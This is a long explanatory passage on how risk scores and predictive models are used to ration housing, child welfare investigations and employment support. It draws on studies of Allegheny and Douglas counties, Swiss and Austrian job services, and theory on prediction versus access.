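| Priority group | People at first | Strict ranking | Strict ranking, ten more | Fixed shares | Fixed shares, ten more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 58% |
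| Middle | 30 | 50% | 17% | 35% | 35% |
| Low | 50 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% |

Under strict ranking, the new arrivals make only the middle group worse off. Small errors in the score also matter a great deal, but only for people near a boundary. Fixed shares protect the lower groups but leave some people in the greatest need without housing while others with less need are housed. Choosing between these policies requires a judgement about fairness, however accurate the score is.

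### The VI-SPDAT and its replacement in Allegheny

For years many American communities ranked people with the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a short questionnaire that staff or volunteers could administer. The second version for single adults had a maximum score of 17. A score of 8 or more pointed to permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term subsidy with support. Scores of 4 to 7 pointed to short-term help with rent, and lower scores to no housing programme.

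With cut-offs like these, the questionnaire has to give similar results each time. If scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and two interviews with the same person correlated at 0.7, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Someone who scored 9 on Monday could easily score 7 on Friday and lose the recommendation for permanent housing.

Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT in Real-World Implementation*, found that agreement between repeated assessments was weaker than it should have been. The type of housing people had received significantly predicted who would return to homeless services, but the total score did not. The result for the score needs some caution, because people with high scores were supposed to get more support, which may have lowered their risk of returning.

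The questionnaire scores also depended on what people were willing to tell a stranger. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey et al., 2019) examined assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. People of colour received lower average scores than white people, and race predicted the result on 11 of the 16 subscales. The Markup later found lower priority scores for Black and Latino people in Los Angeles. Lower scores could in principle reflect less need, but they could also result from differences in trust, in diagnosis and in how people describe their troubles. There was no independent record to check the answers against.

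In 2020 Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a predictive model that uses county records. It ranks people from 1 to 10 by their predicted chance of three events over the next year if they remain homeless: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, and at least four emergency department visits. People with too little history in the records answer questions instead.

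In Allegheny, the model could count Denise's hospital stay even though she didn't mention it, provided the stay appeared in the county's data. But its data on jail bookings depend partly on where police patrol, and someone in serious trouble who avoids hospitals may look safe. The new tool didn't change the federal definition of chronic homelessness or each building's entry rules. Comparing scores under the two tools can show whether the order of the list changed, but the county has to compare referrals, acceptances and move-ins to find out whether different people were housed.

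*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) objects that this research treats prediction and allocation as one problem. It argues that researchers skip earlier questions, such as which harms should count and which service each should lead to. In the Allegheny model, for example, someone had to decide to count a jail booking as a harm but not the loss of contact with family. The paper also argues that an agency should first ask whether it needs an algorithm.

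### What the agency would use without a model

An agency with too few homes has to rank the people who need them. Agencies that distribute benefits mostly do this through "categorical prioritization". Officials decide which characteristics deserve priority, turn measures such as income into categories, and choose how much priority each category confers. Johnson and Zhang (2022) studied this process in waiting lists for housing vouchers and in formulas for funding schools. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, they argue that critics and developers often mistakenly compare an algorithm with a caseworker who has complete discretion, rather than with this process.

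A housing agency might put veterans first, then families below an income limit, then everyone else. The rule is easy to state, and an applicant can check it. Johnson and Zhang point out that the reasons behind such rules are often less clear, and that power can influence which groups officials favour. Their earlier paper, *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* (2019), discusses lists that rank veterans above households burdened by high rents. A predictive model derives its weights from data instead.

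Ordinary rules can also disadvantage the people a programme is meant for, even when no model is involved. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Memo to Members* (2020) summarises a study of voucher rules at 59 housing agencies in Michigan. Many agencies favour local applicants and remove people who don't answer letters sent to their last known address. Nobody publishes an AUC for these rules, but they can push poorer households, who move more often, off the waiting list while better-off applicants keep their places.

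How useful a model looks can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 200 people apply for 20 homes, and 60 of them would have a serious health crisis within a year if they stayed homeless. Picking at random would select six of the 60 on average. The agency's existing categories select 11, and a new model selects 13. The model selects more than twice as many as a lottery would, but only two more than the categories it would replace. That advantage disappears if two of the 13 don't qualify for the vacant homes and their replacements are not among the 60. The test therefore has to apply the same eligibility checks to both methods.

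*A Baseline that Matters* applies this idea by testing machine-learning models against priority categories. It considers a set of models with near-best accuracy, since models with similar overall accuracy may favour different people. An agency could also improve its categories, for instance by no longer removing people over an unanswered letter, and the improved rule would then be the baseline for judging a model.

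The fair comparison for an algorithm depends on the service. It is usually a set of categories for a voucher list, but for Allegheny's hotline it was the screeners' unaided judgement.

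## How frontline workers use a score

Screeners in Allegheny and Douglas counties still had to form their own view of a family after they got a score. A tool's effect therefore depends on how staff combine the score with their own judgment. Researchers have studied this by sitting beside screeners, transcribing their meetings and comparing thousands of their decisions with the scores.

### What the worker knows and what the model knows

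Screeners often know things that are not in any database. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an Allegheny report whose high score seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. Another report had a low score, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the relative, and staff screened the report in. Screeners also consider why someone is calling, for example whether separated parents are reporting each other in retaliation.

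The model can weigh hundreds of records the same way every time, which a busy screener can't do. It also doesn't react to things that offend a screener but may not endanger a child. One Allegheny screener found the score useful for reports of dirty homes, where it was hard to tell a real risk from a personal value judgement.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and useful overrides

Over-reliance means following a score when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova describe two forms of this "automation bias". A screener can make an error of commission by investigating a family only because of a mistakenly high score, or an error of omission by overlooking danger because the score is low. Under-reliance means disregarding a score that would have improved the decision. One cause is "algorithm aversion", in which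 people stop trusting a program after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

An override is useful if it leads to a better result than following the score would have, and the number of overrides can't show that. Suppose the model flags 1,000 reports at the invented agency, and staff see the flags but close 400 of the reports anyway. Harm follows in 300 of the 1,000, so if staff picked the 400 at random, about 120 of them would be harm cases. If only 50 are, staff must be using information that the model doesn't use. The override rate is 40% in both cases. Even the better set of overrides leaves 50 harm cases uninvestigated, while sparing 350 families an investigation.

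### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

Douglas County filmed some screening meetings during its randomised trial, soon after introducing the tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports. Only some of the reports went to teams with access to the score.

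Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report. They took about three minutes to review the family's past records, four and a half to go through the new allegation and three to discuss what to do. They looked up the score only after this discussion, so they usually had an answer in mind already. If the score matched that answer, they said so and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a matching score.

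Teams paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. They had to close a report or send it for investigation, and a middling score didn't support either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another considered such scores useless. One team was unsure about a complicated report and looked up its score, but the score was an 8 and didn't help them decide.

Part of the problem is that the scores are ranks and removal from home is uncommon, so a score in the middle of the scale doesn't mean a moderate risk. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, compared with 35% for children who scored 20. The team could have read its score of 8 as a sign that removal was unlikely. The screen displayed these percentages beside the score, but caseworkers discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers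 either overlooked the percentages or thought the differences in the middle of the scale were too small to matter.

When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually looked for a fault in it instead of reconsidering their decision. They said it gave too much weight to old records or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it left out context. One team closed a report that had scored 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Another team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

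Some of these objections were sound, since the model doesn't use the current allegation. Others were based on guesses. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model didn't use criminal records.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. One team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had decided to close a report of sexual abuse because colleagues were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted those colleagues and proposed a single investigation.

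Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. If one report scored ten points higher than another, its odds of investigation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 times as high. The transcripts are better evidence that scores rarely changed anyone's mind.

The caseworkers didn't oppose the tool in principle. They consulted it as the county had asked, made a game of guessing the score, and didn't see it as a threat to their professional authority. Research on police and courts has found more open resistance. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that child welfare caseworkers may resist less because they have shorter careers in the job and a weaker position than judges on parole boards. The caseworkers may also have followed the procedure more carefully because the tool was new and they knew researchers would study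 the recordings.

### Observations at Allegheny's hotline

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

The county had been using the tool for about five years, but most of these workers knew little about how it worked. The county gave them few details so that they couldn't adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, and some calculated a score without a family member, then again with that person included.

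Workers often guessed scores correctly, but some of what they had learned was wrong, such as the belief that a report with more people on it would always score higher. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators does raise the score, but the model assigns slightly lower risk to children in families with more children. The household's displayed score can still rise if the added child has a high score. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information entered.

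Staff found the score most helpful when they were unsure about a report, and one screener tended to follow it when in a hurry. As in Douglas County, they usually ignored middle scores, from about 10 to 14, so the score of 14 for the teacher's report about the hungry boy would probably have made little difference.

Some workers followed scores they didn't believe. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often supervisors overrode the high-risk default, and staff suspected an unspoken limit on overrides. Supervisors found it tedious to write justifications for overrides, and workers who used the justifications to point out possible errors said they got dismissive replies or none. One supervisor said investigators sometimes complained about having to visit families for no clear reason. The supervisor couldn't easily explain these decisions to investigators, who never see the score.

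Workers' accounts of how they used the score weren't always accurate. One screener said it had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then watched this screener switch from closing a report to investigating it because the score was high. The score wasn't high enough to trigger the default. The study included only 13 workers, so it can't show how common this is.

### Racial gaps with and without staff

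*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions that Allegheny County staff made with the tool's help between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of letting the algorithm decide alone. Under that policy, the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed the other reports. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with a corrected dataset that the county sent the researchers in April 2022. The table shows the corrected figures.

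| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Algorithm alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparity. The disparity in staff decisions is much smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. But it hardly changed when staff began using the tool, so they may have kept it small by deciding much as they had before.

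The comparison may also exaggerate the algorithm's gap. The researchers chose a threshold of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. In the corrected data, however, the algorithm would have screened in 59% of the Black and white children combined, while staff screened in 47%. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of investigations the same. They counted referrals instead of children and excluded different cases, so their percentages differ. The algorithm alone would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. The gap in staff decisions was nine points both before and after staff began using the tool.

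A smaller gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children isn't in itself evidence of good judgement. Suppose someone who knew nothing about the families followed the algorithm for a randomly chosen 40% of children and screened in a random 38% of the rest. This person would screen in about 50% of Black children and 43% of white children, the same rates as staff with the tool.

The accuracy figures also don't show whether staff or the algorithm judged better. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the algorithm was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the algorithm was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which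 is more accurate. Selective labels also distort the measure, because the algorithm may appear wrong about a child whom an investigator would have removed.

Interviews with the same 13 workers suggest some reasons they disagreed with the tool. Nine thought it scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they had little. Black families tend to have more of this history, so correcting for it would narrow the gap. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, and the screener saw no point in investigating the family. Five workers said they made allowances for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they didn't consider race at all, and one supervisor said nobody had intended the smaller gap. The interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data, and staff were by then using a later version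 of the tool.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) conclude in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool itself reduced racial disparities in screening. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool. Cheng and colleagues consider the cause uncertain, because the county introduced the tool for everyone at once and other policies changed around the same time.

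### When the screen displayed the wrong score

For more than a year after its launch, Allegheny's tool often displayed the wrong score. Some of its live database queries returned zero when they should have found past events, so the scores left those events out. Fogliato and colleagues used this fault to study whether staff followed mistaken scores. They compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, and also studied 12,680 referrals from before the launch.

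The displayed score was exactly right for only 22% of referrals. It was too low for 53% and too high for 24%, although it was usually close to the correct score. The "mandatory screen-in" label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it.

After the tool arrived, the share of referrals that staff screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those that should have had the label, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. But staff didn't follow the displayed scores blindly. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as for referrals with the same recalculated score and no error, whereas relying on the displayed score alone should have made the odds lower.

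Referrals that should have had the label were also just as likely to be screened in when it was missing. This suggests that staff did not overlook referrals because the label was absent, but it also means the label probably does not explain the whole rise from 65% to 77%. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still had high displayed scores, and that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general.

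Staff could still read the family's correct history in the county database, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. They may not have noticed that a score was wrong. A screener who had just read about ten earlier reports would have had good reason to worry about a family, whatever its score.

The extra investigations appear to have been justified. When staff screened in a referral whose displayed score was too low, the odds that it led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high as for a correctly scored referral. This result also suggests that the fault didn't affect families at random, which is the study's main weakness. Missing history matters most for families with a lot of it, and they may have been in more danger than other families with the same recalculated score. Staff may have been responding to that danger rather than correcting an error.

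A second problem could make staff look better than they were. Some scores changed on recalculation because the county had since updated its information about the adults in the case. If an investigation uncovered new information, that could raise the recalculated score, and the original would then look too low because staff had investigated. Fogliato and colleagues think such changes are less likely to have affected the scores substantially.

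There is less evidence about scores that were too high, because the mandatory label wrongly appeared on only 41 referrals. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these referrals, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This pattern is consistent with over-reliance, but the referrals are too few to be sure.

### The Swiss job-centre experiment

Caseworkers in Swiss job centres choose which programmes to offer unemployed people. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in several pilot offices used a statistical system to help them. The system predicted how well every available programme would work for each jobseeker and suggested the one with the best predicted result. The caseworkers were free to choose another, and they largely ignored the system. The study covered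 35,390 jobseekers in 2005, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials (*Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*).

Allegheny's screeners complained that their score predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but they had to decide whether the child was safe now. The Swiss system did address the choice its caseworkers had to make, but that was evidently not enough to make them follow its advice.

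The experiment was a poor test of the advice itself. Suppose a better programme would raise a jobseeker's chance of finding work by five percentage points, but caseworkers changed their choice for only one client in 50. The average gain would be a tenth of a percentage point, which even a large study could easily miss.

Staff in some agencies respond to scores more than staff in others, and freedom to disagree only partly explains the difference. Supervisors in Allegheny could override the high-risk default, but they knew that managers were counting overrides. Caseworkers in Douglas County could also disagree with the score and had no such default, and they seldom changed their minds after seeing it.

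Training and trust explain the pattern less well. Douglas County gave its caseworkers a three-hour course, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Allegheny's staff remembered only basic instruction in how to run the tool, and many distrusted it, yet decisions there changed more. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* finds that caseworkers also seem to have been hostile to similar systems for jobseekers in every country it lists, including Australia, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States.

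Incentives therefore seem to matter more than training or trust, though comparing three such different services can't establish this. But pressure to comply pushes workers to follow bad scores as well as good ones. The Allegheny workers who agreed with scores against their own judgement were responding to the same pressure.

### Does human oversight correct mistakes?

Much of the research on other kinds of decisions is discouraging. Cheng and colleagues quote Ben Green, who concluded that most studies find people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. Overrides can also worsen disparities. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on Kentucky bail decisions, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

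The Allegheny fault is better evidence for oversight, particularly as a check on scores that are too low. But the staff who coped with it had the original records and, in many cases, experience of screening without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Newer staff may be making fuller use of good advice, or they may be less able to recognise bad advice. If the second explanation is right, oversight will weaken as experienced workers leave.

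Workers' reliance on a score can grow or shrink over time. Some Allegheny workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, partly because they had given up on improving it. In the large western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the tool's influence on decisions faded.

None of these studies can reliably distinguish good individual overrides from bad ones. One Douglas County team closed a report of possible neglect with a score of 19, partly because nothing suggested that the child was malnourished. The team may have recognised a harmless family that the model had misjudged, or it may have explained away a correct warning. The transcript includes the team's reasons but not what happened to the child. Allegheny's data include later events, but those events depend partly on whether staff investigated.

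An agency could learn more by sending an experienced worker to visit a random sample of the families whose reports staff had closed despite a high score. If the worker found danger about as often as investigators did in other high-scoring families, the overrides would be adding little. The check would impose visits on some families whom staff had meant to leave alone, and it would miss any harm that wasn't visible during a visit.

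## Funding and the number of service places

An agency can help only as many families as it has places for, even if staff use every score well. The number of places also affects how much a more accurate score can help. Nobody needs a ranking when there is room for everyone, and a better ranking can improve only a few decisions when there is room for very few.

### Extra accuracy and extra places

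Suppose the invented agency runs a family support programme and offers its places to the families with the highest scores. As before, a child later suffers harm in 800 of the 10,000 reports, and the 1,000 highest-scoring reports include 300 of these cases. The agency could pay for a better model that finds 10% more harm cases with the same number of places, or keep its model and add 100 places.

| Places | Harm cases reached now | Extra cases with the better model | Extra cases with 100 more places |
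|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 | 35 |
| 500 | 180 | 18 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 440 | 44 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 places, expanding the programme reaches almost nine times as many additional harm cases as improving the model. At some point between 500 and 1,000 places, improving the model starts to reach more. A better model improves the selection of families for every place, so its benefit grows with the programme. Added places go to families further down the risk ranking, where harm is rarer.

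### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns this comparison into a formula. Let α be the share of people a programme can serve, and γ the correlation between the benefit a model predicts for each person and the benefit they would actually get. V(α, γ) is the average benefit across the whole population if the agency serves the people with the highest predictions. The prediction-access ratio is

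[V(α + Δα, γ) − V(α, γ)] / [V(α, γ + Δγ) − V(α, γ)]

The ratio divides the gain from a small increase in access by the gain from a small increase in accuracy. If the two increases are the same size, a ratio above 1 means that increasing access does more good.

In Perdomo's main model, benefits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value is then

V(α, γ) = αμ + γσφ(z)

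where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share α begins, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. A lottery would achieve αμ, and prediction adds the rest. The value rises at a rate of μ + γσz as access increases and σφ(z) as accuracy increases. When α is small, φ(z) is close to αz, so the ratio is roughly

(1/α) × (μ/(σz) + γ)

If the average benefit is small compared with the differences between people, the expression simplifies to γ/α. Perdomo proves that, for equal steps, the true ratio is between 1/4 and 1 times the longer expression, provided the programme serves less than 5% of people even after a modest expansion.

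If a programme serves 2% of people and its model has a correlation of 0.4, explaining 16% of the variation in benefit, the short formula gives 0.4/0.02 = 20. The exact rates give about 17 if the average benefit is close to zero, and more if it is higher.

This comparison makes the case for more places look stronger than it is, because the two steps are very different in size. One percentage point of extra access takes the programme from 2% of people to 3%, a 50% increase in places. The matching step in accuracy only takes the correlation from 0.40 to 0.41. Equal proportional increases have nearly equal effects here. Adding 10% more places would increase the total benefit by about 8%, and a 10% higher correlation would increase it by 10%.

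An agency therefore also needs to know the costs. Perdomo's rule is to expand access if the ratio is greater than the cost of the step in access divided by the cost of the step in accuracy. For a population of 10,000 and a ratio of 17, this means adding 100 places if they cost less than 17 times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01.

Perdomo also analyses services that either help a person or don't, such as tutoring meant to lead to graduation. The ratio then grows faster as places become scarcer, roughly in proportion to 1/α raised to the power 1/(1 − γ²). With a correlation γ of 0.4, halving the number of places multiplies the ratio by about 2.3 instead of 2. When places are very scarce, nearly everyone at the top of the list would benefit anyway, so making the list more accurate would correct few mistakes.

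These results are theorems about idealised populations. They assume that the service would help a large share of people and that the programme has too few places for all of them. These assumptions fit cash payments or tutoring better than child protection investigations, which can harm families. The model must also predict how much each person would benefit, whereas most of the scores described so far predict risk. Perdomo also assumes that the agency already has plenty of past cases, so it can improve its predictions only by learning more about each person. Wisconsin's school dropout system, for example, had about 40 items of information on each of more than 300,000 students.

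### Finding the people who are worst off

Many agencies try to find the people in greatest need rather than those who would gain most. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapt the ratio to this aim. They measure a programme's value by the share of the worst-off group that it reaches, which is the model's recall. They measure gains in accuracy in R², the share of variation explained, so their ratios are not directly comparable with Perdomo's.

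For normally distributed data, small gains in accuracy provably matter most when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when it explains almost all of it and there are exactly as many places as people in need. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, a small increase in access is worth at least as much as an equal increase in R², provided that the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population and there are no more places than people in the group. The best predictions of school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, with an R² of 0.19, would fall within this range.

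The researchers then used German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011, and tested its predictions of the length of spells that began in 2015. Its R² was 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. If an employment office had given extra attention to the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed. With room for 25% of jobseekers, it would have reached 56%. To reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, it would have needed room for about 40% of all jobseekers.

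Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared a ten-percentage-point increase in capacity with a 0.1 increase in R². When the office already used the trained model, extra capacity generally helped more, especially when places were scarce. But if the office had been choosing people at random and already had room for at least 10% of them, the first 0.1 increase in R² helped more.

The researchers used data on real people and their spells of unemployment, but they simulated improvements to the model by shrinking all its errors in the same proportion, and no office gave anyone extra help. They also counted attention to someone who would soon have found work as harmless, although it uses up a caseworker's time.

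*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, a 2026 follow-up by Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, also considers costs and finds that the answer depends on the programme's purpose. It simulates cash transfers using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting the information needed to rank a household cost about $13, and each transfer was worth $100, both adjusted for local prices. The simulated programme had information on 20% of households and could pay 5%.

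When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, extra transfers did more than extra surveys, but their higher cost cancelled out the advantage, so the programme was already dividing its money well. Under a measure that gives more weight to helping the very poorest, the programme could do more good for the same money by paying for more surveys and fewer transfers. The households, surveys and prices were the same in both cases, so the value of accuracy depended on a judgement about whom to help.

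### Scarcity and gaps between groups

Scarcity also affects how a ranking divides places between groups. Moon and Guha derive the gap between two groups' chances of a place when one group has more members in the high-priority category. They measure the gap as both the difference between the chances and their ratio. Under strict ranking, the difference changes steadily as places are added, but the ratio can change sharply when one group's chance is close to zero. For instance, if the chances are 40% and 1%, adding one percentage point to both leaves the difference at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20.

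One example uses shelter counts from a large North American city in October 2024. Suppose the city housed 5% of the people in its shelters and put families ahead of single adults. About 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get housing, because a larger share of refugees were in families. The difference is about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26% more likely to get housing. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%. The counts are real, but the allocation rules are hypothetical and the 70/30 split is arbitrary.

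Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, go further and argue that a more accurate ranking can make such gaps worse. In their model, two groups have normally distributed risks with the same spread but different averages. The agency serves everyone whose score is above a cut-off, t. If D is the ratio of the two groups' chances of a place, they prove that as places become very scarce

ln D ≈ tρΔ

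apart from a term that stays bounded. Here ρ is the correlation between score and true risk, and Δ is the gap between the groups' average risks in standard deviations. A higher cut-off and a more accurate score multiply each other's effect on ln D, so the ratio itself grows exponentially.

In a simulation of 20,000 people, two groups differed in average risk by half a standard deviation. With places for 5% of people and a perfectly accurate score, the system chose 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the other. Under the same model, it would choose about 6% and 4% using a score with a correlation of 0.4. The less accurate score narrows the gap in selection rates because it makes the selection partly random.

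The researchers also used two sets of real records. For 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, a language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. With places for 5% of families, 9.1% of those served by inner-city teams would have received one, compared with 3.2% of the rest. These percentages represent only about 16 and 13 families, so the ratio is uncertain. The second set covered 135,482 American breast cancer patients, whom a model ranked by their risk of dying from the disease within five years. With places for 5% of patients, 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients would have received one. In both sets, adding random noise to the scores narrowed the gap. Neither test followed an agency that changed the accuracy of a tool it was using.

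The theorem is sound, but a wider gap isn't always a fault, as the cancer data show. In those records, 10.7% of the Black patients and 5.5% of the white patients died of breast cancer within five years. Black patients were about twice as likely as white patients to die, and also about twice as likely to get a place. Adding noise would have made the groups' chances of getting a place more equal by moving places from patients at higher risk to patients at lower risk.

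Moon and colleagues accept that whether a gap is harmful depends partly on whether the agency is handing out a benefit or a burden. The source of the gap also matters. If one group has higher scores because police or caseworkers watch it more closely, a model that predicts those records more accurately will send more investigations to that group without finding more harm. Their proposal to put people into broad bands and hold a lottery within each band has more appeal in such cases. They also recommend that agencies report how the gap would change if funding fell, which few accuracy tests would show.

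### When funding rules change what a score means

Ranking people by need assumes that those in the greatest need should come first. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use its scores differently. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe a model that divided jobseekers into three groups:

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
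|---|---|---|
| A | Over 66% for at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less |
| B | Everyone else | Most |
| C | Under 25% for at least six months' work in the next two years | Less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the job chances of groups A and C, so it planned to concentrate its spending on group B. Someone whose predicted chance of longer-term work fell from 30% to 20% could therefore lose support, whereas an office that put the people at highest risk first would give them higher priority.

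The rule also makes bias harder to assess. One published version of the model deducted points for being a woman, and counted caring duties only against women. A deduction could reduce a woman's support if she was near the lower cut-off and moved into group C, or increase it if she was near the upper cut-off and moved from group A into group B. Which effect would be more common can't be determined from the model's accuracy alone.

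The AMS tested the system but never introduced it nationwide. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, and the AMS had to delete everything it had developed. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system complied with data protection law, because advisers could override its recommendations. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer existed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes AMS head Johannes Kopf as saying the service will not revive it. The ban had wiped out almost all of the roughly €2.5 million invested in the system.

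Funding can change what help people with a given score receive, even when the model stays the same. American communities with coordinated entry depend partly on federal grants, which come with conditions. Suppose Denise, the woman sleeping in her car, lives in a community that can house everyone who scores 12 or more. A new grant rule then limits spending on permanent housing, and the community can house only people who score 15 or more. Denise still scores 13 and needs housing just as much, but she now goes on a waiting list. If people with scores of 12 to 14 then have more crises than before, an evaluator who didn't know about the rule might blame the assessment.

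Money can also affect the score itself. If a foster carer's payment depended on an assessment of the child's needs, a caseworker who feared losing the placement would have a reason to rate those needs higher. The score would then partly reflect how hard it was to find foster carers, and a model trained on such scores would reproduce this effect.

A child welfare agency may also use several prioritisation algorithms at different stages of the same case, according to fieldwork by Saxena and Guha that Moon and Guha cite. If a hotline score brings 50 more families to an agency whose treatment programme has room for ten, a second ranking determines who gets help. Improving the hotline score will then do little for most of those families.

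### Rationing with the places there are

None of this helps a manager who has 100 places today and 1,000 families who want them. The manager can't increase the budget and still has to choose which families get a place. A lottery is one option, but Moon and Guha acknowledge that it may be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's needs are far more urgent than others'.

An agency that already holds the right records may also be able to improve its ranking for much less than new places would cost. In the German records, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that most of the benefit of prediction came from data on jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency, so a simple rule based on that history might be enough. In the earlier German study, a small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did almost as well as the complex model.

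Suppose each place in the invented agency's programme costs $5,000 and the better model costs $50,000. With 1,000 places, the model costs about $1,700 for each extra harm case reached, while adding 100 places costs about $36,000 for each. With only 100 places, the model is still slightly cheaper, at $12,500 per extra case compared with about $14,300 for added places. If the model cost $100,000, adding places would be cheaper for the smaller programme.

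Improving the ranking is the cheaper option, but it can still leave most of the children who later suffer harm without a place. With 100 places, even a perfect ranking could reach at most 100 of the 800 children. To reach the other 700, the agency would need more places.

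## Choosing people by risk or by expected benefit

Giving a place to a child who would otherwise suffer harm does no good unless the service works for that child. Counting how many such children a programme reaches doesn't show whether it helped them. A programme may help some families a great deal and others hardly at all, and the families at highest risk may be among those it hardly helps. A few months' rent could save the home of someone who has just lost a job, but do little for someone with no income, a serious illness and large debts. A family with a long history may already have tried everything the agency offers.

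### Two ways to rank the same families

In the notation used earlier for counterfactual risk assessment, Y(1) is now the outcome if a family gets the service, and Y(0) the outcome if it doesn't. A family's risk, given what the agency knows about it (X), is E[Y(0) | X = x]. The treatment effect is the average difference the service makes to such families:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

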